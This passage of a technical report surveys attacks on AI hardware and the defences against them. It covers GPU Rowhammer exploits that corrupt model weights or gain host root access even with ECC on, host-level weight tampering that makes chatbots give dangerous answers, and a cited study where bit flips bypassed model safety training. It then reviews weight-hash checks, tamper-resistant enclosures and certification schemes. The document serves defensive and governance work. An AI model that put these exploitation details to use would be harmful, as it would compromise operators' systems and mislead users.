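Two of the four cells affected the top exponent bit. With either of them, the most damaging attempt cut one model's accuracy from 80 percent to below 0.1 percent, and the other four models did no better. The other two affected fraction bits and made almost no difference to accuracy.

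An operator would probably notice this damage quickly, because the models did no better than guessing among the test's thousand categories. More careful attacks may be harder to spot. In a study cited in the researchers' later work, at most 25 chosen bit flips made language models ignore their safety training.

A small team can develop an attack like GPUHammer, whose three authors included a second-year doctoral student and a fourth-year undergraduate, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. The attack works only if the attacker and victim share a GPU, their data is in the same memory bank, and the card's error correction is off.

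### From one bit to the whole server

In spring 2026, three further attacks used Rowhammer on the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. These tables determine which memory each program can access, and NVIDIA's GPUs store them in the same memory chips as users' data. The attacker gets one of their own table entries placed on a weak cell. If Rowhammer flips a bit in that cell so that the entry points to another page table, the attacker can rewrite that table and gain access to the GPU's entire memory.

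In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this access to copy a language model's weights. They also recovered the secret key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges that another program performed on the GPU.

A GPU can also read and write the server's main memory. Servers limit this access with an IOMMU, which checks every memory request from a device and blocks those outside the areas the operating system has assigned to that device. If the IOMMU is off, an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can reach all of the server's memory. Two of the three attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, took over the host this way.

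GPUBreach took over the host even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU access some shared memory so it can send messages to its driver. Each message includes its length, but the driver didn't check that the message would fit in the space reserved for it. The researchers forged a message that was too long, which made the driver overwrite its own data and gave them root access. They found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. NVIDIA could close this route by adding the missing checks to the driver, without changing the memory chips.

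Root access turns attacker A, who can only run programs, into attacker B, who controls the host. GPUBreach therefore matters even on a server where nobody else shares the GPU. Lin and colleagues assumed, however, that the attacker can learn certain operating system memory addresses through a side channel.

### Error correction and GPUThor

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. In a small version with seven numbered bits, three of them are checks:

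- check 1 covers bits 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- check 2 covers bits 2, 3, 6 and 7;
- check 4 covers bits 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Each check fails if an odd number of the bits it covers have flipped. An eighth bit does the same for the whole group.

| Flipped bits | Failed checks | Does the eighth bit report an odd number? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 and 4, which add up to 6 | Yes | The memory controller flips bit 6 back |
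| 3 and 5 | 2 and 4 | No | The controller detects an error it can't correct |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 1 | Yes | The controller "corrects" bit 1, which was right, and four bits are now wrong |

This kind of ECC corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but three flipped bits can look the same as one. Lin and colleagues infer that NVIDIA's version uses one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data.

All the attacks up to GPUBreach produced so few bit flips that two almost never fell in the same group, so ECC stopped them. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on. On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6 percent of the memory, and it slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 percent in the GPUHammer tests. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

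*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) showed that ECC was not enough protection. Earlier attacks opened the decoy rows as often as the rows beside the target, which wasted much of the available time. GPUThor opens the rows beside the target far more often and still avoids the built-in defence. On four NVIDIA workstation cards with GDDR6 (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), it produced 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte with ECC off.

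The researchers then turned on ECC on their A6000. In four banks, GPUThor caused 94 errors that ECC could detect but not correct, about one an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. If a reset takes 20 minutes, an attacker could keep a rented GPU out of service for more than a fifth of the time.

The researchers also gained root access with ECC on. ECC treated one triple bit flip as a corrected error, and the exploit based on it worked even with the IOMMU on. Some double flips were useful too, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects one, long enough to use a corrupted page table. The double-flip method requires the IOMMU to be off, which is often the default on Ubuntu Linux.

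With ECC off, GPUThor gained root access on an A6000 in 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method. With ECC on, finding suitable memory cells took about four days, after which the attack itself took under two minutes.

| Attack | Flips per GB on the A6000, ECC off | Defences on during the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | None | Ruins another user's model |
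| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | None | Root access to the host |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | None | Root access to the host |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | IOMMU | Root access to the host |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | ECC and IOMMU | Root access to the host |

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers could test this only on the A6000, because the other three were rented and the provider didn't let customers turn ECC on.

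NVIDIA published a security notice on August 21, and the researchers planned to release their code on November 15. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing resources among American researchers, told its members that the flaw had no number in the CVE list, the public register of vulnerabilities. It also told them that Rowhammer is not specific to NVIDIA.

An operator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which may reveal an attack in progress, but the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Stronger error correction or memory that counts how often each row opens would give better protection, but both require new hardware.

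### High-bandwidth memory

No one seems to have published a successful Rowhammer attack on the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of a data-centre GPU. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A100 with GPUHammer or on an A30 with GPUThor. GPUThor also failed on several newer cards with GDDR6 and on the RTX 4090.

These results don't prove that HBM is immune. The GPUThor test covered one gigabyte of each card's memory, and different access patterns might work better. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 openings, not many more than the A6000 needed. The H100 and B200 use newer HBM with error correction inside the memory chips, which would hide single flips from attackers and researchers. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's notice suggests that several generations up to Blackwell may be affected.

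For now, Rowhammer is a proven danger mainly to owners of the four workstation cards and to the companies that rent them out. The largest models run on data-centre GPUs, where an attacker would more likely attack through the host.

### Rewriting the weights from the host

On October 29, 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack of this kind. CNN first reported it in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). The easiest target is the host, with its operating system and graphics drivers, according to *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), although CNN's headline refers to AI hardware. The attacker needs high privileges on the server (attacker B) but doesn't need Rowhammer.

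*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, by the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), describes how researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second example, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate treatment. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users don't notice it. Two outside hardware experts endorsed the findings.

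These changes are more dangerous than the damage from GPUHammer because the model still seems to work. Eclypsium's report also warns that an altered model could write insecure code, for instance by weakening the checks on a website's certificate.

Someone with enough privileges can change the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and other data in memory as well as the weights, according to the report's warning, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). The report calls the difference between the verified model and the one producing the answers an "integrity gap".

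NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access protections block this attack. The reply doesn't contradict the demonstration, which NVIDIA helped to produce, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). The protections help only customers whose operator has turned them on. Eclypsium sells products for checking firmware and hardware, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem, but its point is sound.

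### Checking the weights during operation

NVIDIA signs the models it distributes. Each comes with hashes of all its files and a signature that covers the whole set, so a customer can detect a changed file before loading it. This check does not detect changes made to the weights afterwards.

The weights shouldn't change while the model runs, so a program could detect tampering by hashing them in GPU memory at intervals and comparing each hash with the original.

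How long a check takes depends on where the program hashes the weights. Copying 70 gigabytes of weights out of a protected GPU at 10 gigabytes a second would take 7 seconds and keep the link busy. A GPU that reads its own memory at 8 terabytes a second could read them in about 9 milliseconds. Even if calculating the hash took a hundred times as long as reading the data, a check every minute would use about 1.5 percent of the GPU's time. The reference hash has to be computed from the weights in the form they take in memory, since software often converts or rearranges them on loading.

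If a check fails, the operator can reload the weights from a verified copy, because neither Rowhammer nor an overwrite damages the chip permanently. But users may already have received bad answers. An attacker who knows the schedule could restore the original weights before each check, so the checks should run at random times.

Checking for implausible values takes even less computation. A weight of 32,768 would stand out among weights smaller than 1. This check would catch the damage from GPUHammer but not a careful edit that keeps every weight in its normal range.

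Hashing the weights also misses changes to other data in memory. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues altered a single instruction in the GPU-memory copy of NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library. Without changing any weights, this reduced the accuracy of five classifiers from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent, and their running time changed by less than 7 percent. An operator would therefore need to hash the program code as well. The key-value cache is harder to check because it changes with every token.

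*Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a different approach, developed by the security company Stealthium. In the paper's test, a malicious Python module inside the AI service rewrote the model's weights in GPU memory to corrupt its answers. Stealthium's sensor traces each GPU task back to the code that started it, which could reveal a module that has no reason to write to the weights. The company is still developing a way to detect the changed weights themselves.

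All of these checks depend on software that the attacker might control. Someone with root access can make the checking program report the expected hash no matter what the memory contains. The check therefore has to run where the host can't interfere with it.

### Is a GPU in confidential mode better off?

NVIDIA's confidential mode keeps an intruder on the host from overwriting the weights directly. The customer can run the checking program inside the confidential virtual machine.

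The mode also assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine. The GPUHammer paper notes that this rules out that attack, because another customer's data never shares a memory bank with the victim's. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which divides one GPU among several users, has a similar effect because it gives each user separate memory channels.

It is less clear whether page-table attacks would work in confidential mode. GPUBreach lists both confidential mode and Multi-Instance GPU as "unknown". In confidential mode, NVIDIA's driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so a similar attack by untrusted code there would probably give the attacker control of that machine, not of the host. This would still expose the model to any untrusted program the customer allows to use the GPU.

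Confidential mode doesn't protect against a malicious module like the one in Stealthium's test either, because the module runs inside the virtual machine with the same access as the rest of the service. It also doesn't help once an attacker has broken into the virtual machine through the host processor.

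## How is tamper resistance built and certified?

Software checks on a GPU can't stop someone who opens the server and attacks the chips directly. NVIDIA and the designers of Caliptra leave attacker D, who opens a chip's package, out of scope. For decades, banks have bought hardware designed to withstand such an attacker, and several groups now want to adapt it for AI servers.

Tamper resistance makes an intrusion slow and expensive. Tamper evidence means an intrusion leaves traces the attacker can't easily hide, such as a broken seal. Tamper response means the device detects an intrusion and reacts automatically. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the reaction can range from erasing secrets to permanent self-destruction.

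Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the device. An inspection can reveal that a data-centre operator has modified a server, but it can't recover stolen model weights. Nobody inspects a camera that an attacker has bought, so the camera's chip needs tamper resistance or tamper response.

### Defences inside the chip

Secure elements and the chips in bank cards combine several defences.

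| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Metal shield | A layer of fine wires above the circuits carries changing signals. If someone cuts a wire, the wrong signal arrives at the other end |
| Light sensors | They react when someone opens the package or aims a laser at the chip |
| Temperature sensors | They react to extreme cold, which makes memory keep its contents longer after the power goes off |
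| Scrambled buses | The chip encrypts or reorders the data on its internal wires, so a needle placed on a wire picks up nothing readable |

A well-equipped laboratory can sometimes get past these defences. A focused ion beam, which cuts and adds metal on a tiny scale, can be used to bypass part of a shield. jonathan h, who writes for TamperSec, a company developing enclosures for AI hardware, thinks such beams are precise enough to modify current GPUs. A metal shield also covers only the front of the chip, and some laser methods read circuits through the silicon at the back.

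Scrambling can't protect the arithmetic units, which need plaintext, so Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for an accelerator's compute cores and memory as well as its root of trust. They warn that these features take chip makers years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them early.

Chips are slow and expensive to develop, so makers include these defences to varying degrees and not in every chip in a device, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018). A device with several chips may therefore need a protective enclosure around all of them.

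### A bank's security module

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer that stores secret keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Banks use HSMs to check PINs and authorise payments. IBM's 4758, a card that plugs into a server, was the first product to reach the highest level of the American government's certification for such modules, Tech Monitor reported. A module of this kind works as follows:

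1. A mesh of thin conductive tracks surrounds the circuit board.
2. A battery-powered circuit monitors the mesh at all times, even when the card is in a box on its way to the customer.
3. A small memory inside the mesh holds a master key, which encrypts the other secrets.
4. If the mesh changes, or if other sensors detect radiation, an abnormal voltage or extreme heat or cold, the circuit erases the master key.

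The sensors must detect drilling without being triggered by changes in temperature. Suppose a copper track has a resistance of 1,000 ohms and the alarm goes off at a change of 5 percent. Cutting the track stops the current, and bridging half of it with a wire lowers the resistance to about 500 ohms, so either sets off the alarm. But copper's resistance rises by about 0.4 percent per degree, so warming the module by 40 degrees would raise it to about 1,160 ohms and cause a false alarm. Comparing the resistance of two neighbouring tracks prevents this, because both warm up together.

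Batteries run out and take up space. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes meshes that don't need a battery. The device measures tiny manufacturing differences in the mesh's capacitance (its ability to hold charge) and derives a key from them, as some chips do with SRAM. Drilling changes the capacitance, so the device can no longer derive the key. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* presents such a cover made with standard flexible circuit boards.

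This method may take seconds to derive the key, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds. In use, the key also passes through ordinary wires and registers, where an attacker might read it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the device could keep checking the mesh after deriving the key.

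*Technical Options* reports no public break of the current top-rated modules but says that states can probably defeat even the best enclosures. A mesh also does not protect against flawed software. In 2001, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge extracted keys from a 4758 by exploiting flaws in its banking software.

### Why an AI server is harder to seal

Heat is the most obvious problem. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which must pass through the enclosure. A mesh between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside the enclosure, air or liquid has to get in and out. *Technical Options* suggests passing air through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, or using a closed liquid loop that releases its heat at the enclosure wall.

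The cables that constantly carry data between GPUs are another weak point, and everything that leaves the enclosure needs encryption. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of an H100's computing power, though dedicated circuits might reduce this. Blackwell GPUs already encrypt these links.

An HSM can erase a short master key almost instantly, but a GPU with unencrypted memory has to overwrite the data itself. At 8 terabytes a second, overwriting 200 gigabytes takes at least 25 milliseconds, and the GPU needs power throughout.

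Repairs may be the hardest problem. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) uses figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 96 a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. At that rate, a sealed server with eight GPUs would have a failure about every nine months, and a sealed rack with 72 GPUs would have one about once a month. If every failure were permanent, half of the rack's GPUs would have failed after four years. A restart probably fixes many failures, so the real loss should be smaller.

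A maker could put spare GPUs in each enclosure or seal each GPU separately. Sealing a whole rack is easier to design because the enclosure doesn't have to fit tightly around each chip. But an attacker who gets through the rack's enclosure reaches all the GPUs inside, and its larger surface has more room for flaws.

### flexHEG and other proposals

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, is a proposal to build AI hardware that lets outsiders verify that it is following agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. An early version appeared in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024). FlexHEG's tamper protection has to work against the hardware's owner, who might want to break the rules.

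*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure containing one or more AI chips and a "guarantee processor", which checks what they do. If someone breaks in, a separate circuit wipes the secrets, including the key that signs the chip's reports. It can also disable the chip permanently, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. The circuit has no connection to the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

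Some of the parts exist as prototypes. *Technical Options* mentions a flexHEG prototype that measures power use in detail, and an enclosure that detects intrusion by how radio waves travel inside it. Researchers had tested the enclosure only with metal probes, so it might miss a tool made of another material. TamperSec says its product prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, but its product description gives no test results.

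*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) tested a more drastic response to tampering, destroying the chip with small explosive charges, on NVIDIA P100 GPUs. Of eight tests, four destroyed the chip, one only knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had an unclear result. The talk describes the method as suitable for immediate use, which seems premature. The tests didn't include a tamper sensor, and the charges raise problems of safety, transport and permits. Erasing keys is enough to protect a model, so destruction makes sense only for preventing the owner from using the chip.

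*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes tamper evidence for whole data centres. Cameras, microphones, radar and vibration sensors would show whether someone had opened the hardware, without revealing what it was computing. Inspectors would visit often at first, then mainly at random or when the operator replaced equipment. Power sensors need more care, because detailed readings can leak data from a GPU even in confidential mode.

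Such evidence would support other kinds of monitoring. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, for example, assumes that the operator can't touch the probe that measures a GPU's current.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100s each. The host institute's testers will try to defeat the monitoring, including by physical tampering, and will publish failures as well as successes. Lucid Computing cites an assessment by the company Amodo that rated physical security in this field "not on track".

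### Objections to sealed AI hardware

False alarms could make a sensitive enclosure expensive. If each of 100,000 sealed GPUs averaged one false alarm per century, the cluster would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. An operator can recover from an erased key by attesting the GPU again and reloading the model, provided the maker allows the GPU back into service, but a destroyed chip is a total loss.

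Whoever holds the keys that authorise new rules or firmware could change what the chips permit, so *Technical Options* proposes that every designated party must consent to an update. It also suggests using guarantee processors from three manufacturers and acting only when two agree, so that one compromised processor could not shut down the chips. This protects better against a dishonest manufacturer than against a government that can compel several manufacturers.

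Other proposals would avoid relying on sealed chips. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* proposes recording cryptographic fingerprints of all traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. Both sides could monitor the recording equipment through passive optical splitters, so neither would have to trust a chip supplied by the other. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system also meant to work with existing hardware, which relies on guards, access controls and wiring inspections. These designs avoid the cooling problem but still need someone to watch the building. A hidden cable or radio link would defeat the traffic recorder, and nobody has yet tested the recorder as a complete system.

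### What certificates measure

Physical attacks range from simple ones to those that require trained people and considerable resources (Weingart, *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*). A certificate is therefore informative only if the buyer knows which attacks the laboratory tried and which part it tested.

FIPS 140-3 is the American government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that handles keys and encryption. It has four levels. The physical requirements are, in short:

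| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure; opening a cover or door erases the keys |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Few products reach Level 4. *SpaceTEE* (2017) counted 13 Level 4 modules among 332 certified under earlier versions of the standard, and *Technical Options* found four Level 4 devices on sale in 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. IBM (2023) states that its 4770 card meets Level 4 of the previous version, FIPS 140-2, in all applicable areas. NIST, the American standards agency, certified the older 4769 at the same overall level in *Certificate #4079*, but has since moved that certificate to its historical list.

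FIPS 140-3 covers only the cryptographic module, so a certificate for a GPU's encryption engine would not show whether the plaintext weights in the GPU's memory are protected.

Common Criteria, an international standard widely used for bank-card chips, rates how hard a product is to attack. A laboratory looks for attacks and gives each one points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. The general scoring table would give the voltage attack on Tesla's Hardware 3 roughly these points:

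| Factor | First attack | Repeat using the published work |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 (three months) | 1 (one week) |
| Skill | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Inside knowledge | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the device | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
| Total | 20 | 8 |

The standard's levels of resistance run from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. For a product to pass AVA_VAN.3, no practical attack on it may score below 14. The thresholds for AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 are 20 and 25. A chip open to the first Tesla attack would therefore fail only at the highest level, but one open to the repeat, which scored 8, would fail at every level. A chip's rating can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a new attack.

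PSA Certified and SESIP are simpler schemes for connected devices and their chips. At Level 3 of both, laboratories test what STMicroelectronics calls "logical, board, and basic physical resistance". These tests mostly cover attacker C, not an attacker D with an ion beam. The schemes overlap, and a SESIP Level 3 profile maps PSA's requirements onto its own.

### Which AI chips have a certificate?

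The STM32N6 received PSA Level 3 certification in April 2025, according to PSA Certified's *STM32N65x Arm®‑based 32-bit MCU* (2025). The larger STM32MP2 processors, which ST also sells for AI on small devices, have two certificates. PSA Certified's *Security Assurance Certificate* (2025) covers only the root-of-trust component of one model, while PSA Certified's *Security Assurance Certificate* (2026) covers three groups of chips.

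| Chip | Date | Certificate | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM32N65x | April 26, 2025 | PSA Level 3 | Hardware 2.0 with boot ROM 5.1 |
| STM32MP25x | January 30, 2025 | PSA Level 3, root-of-trust component | Hardware 2.1 |
| STM32MP21x, 23x and 25x, C and F variants | July 27, 2026 | PSA Level 3 | Hardware 1.1, 2.2 and 2.2 |

The STM32N6's certificate lists only one piece of software, the boot ROM. It doesn't cover the driver that mistakenly encrypted external memory with a key of zeros, or the software that encrypts weights for the NPU. A camera maker can therefore use a certified chip and still leave its AI model exposed. STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6xx security guidance for SESIP level 3 certification* describes how to configure the chip for that certification.

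STMicroelectronics' *Cyber security information for certified products* warns that a certificate applies only to the listed versions and settings. The STM32MP25's 2026 certificate, for instance, doesn't cover version 2.1. None of these certificates covers a data-centre accelerator.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

These certificates are voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets legal requirements for hardware and software sold there, including chips sold as components. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, it applies in stages:

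- Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and more details within 72.
- From December 11, 2027, new products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, and must have secure default settings and protection for stored data. Makers must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

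Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The type of product determines who checks it.

| Product | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Microprocessors and microcontrollers with security functions | The maker, if it fully applies recognised European standards; otherwise an outside body |
| Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | An outside body, or a European certification scheme |
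| HSMs, smartcards and secure elements | The same, unless the European Commission makes European certification compulsory |

A microcontroller with an NPU and secure boot probably belongs in the first row. It is less clear where a data-centre GPU belongs. A PSA certificate may help a maker document its security, but it doesn't replace the legal assessment.

The Act requires makers to assess the risks of their product and choose suitable protections, but it doesn't require every chip to have shields or a mesh. The maker of a camera chip, for example, would need to consider that an owner might open the case. A company that builds accelerators only for its own data centres probably doesn't have to comply for those chips, because it never puts them on the market.
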